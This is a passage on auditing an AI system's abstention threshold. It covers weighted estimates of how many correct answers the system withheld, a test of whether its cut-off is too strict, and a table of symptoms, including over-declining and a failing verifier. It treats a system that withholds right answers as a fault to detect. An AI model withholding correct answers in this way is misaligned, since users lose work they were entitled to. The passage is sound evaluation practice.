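The two groups of declined cases need different weights. Suppose the system declined 1,000 cases, 200 of them just below the cut-off. The graders check 100 of those 200 and find that 80 would have been right, and they check 50 of the other 800 and find that 10 would have been right. The estimated number of right answers withheld is 200 × 0.8 + 800 × 0.2 = 320, or 32% of the declined cases. Without the weights, the estimate would be 90 out of 150, or 60%.

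Withholding those answers may have been justified, because only 80% of the answers just below the cut-off were right, and the threshold was 90%. If at least 96 of the 100 had been right, the cut-off would probably be too strict. A group with a true accuracy of 90% produces such a result only about 2% of the time, compared with about 82% for a group with a true accuracy of 97%.

| Finding | Likely meaning |
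|---|---|
| Accepted cases just above the cut-off are right clearly less than 90% of the time | The cut-off has become too lax |
| At least 96 of 100 cases just below it are right | The cut-off has become too strict |
| High-scoring and low-scoring cases are right equally often | The score no longer separates right from wrong, and moving the cut-off won't help |
| Coverage has changed, but cases with the same score are right as often as before | The tasks have become easier or harder, and the cut-off still works |
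| The system starts answering tasks with no good candidate | The verifier is failing, or the generator's mistakes have become more convincing |

A random sample of 100 accepted cases may contain only a few near the cut-off, so checking the first of these signs usually means grading extra cases near it. Two earlier hints that the system has become too strict are that users keep rephrasing declined requests and that staff end up using answers it withheld.
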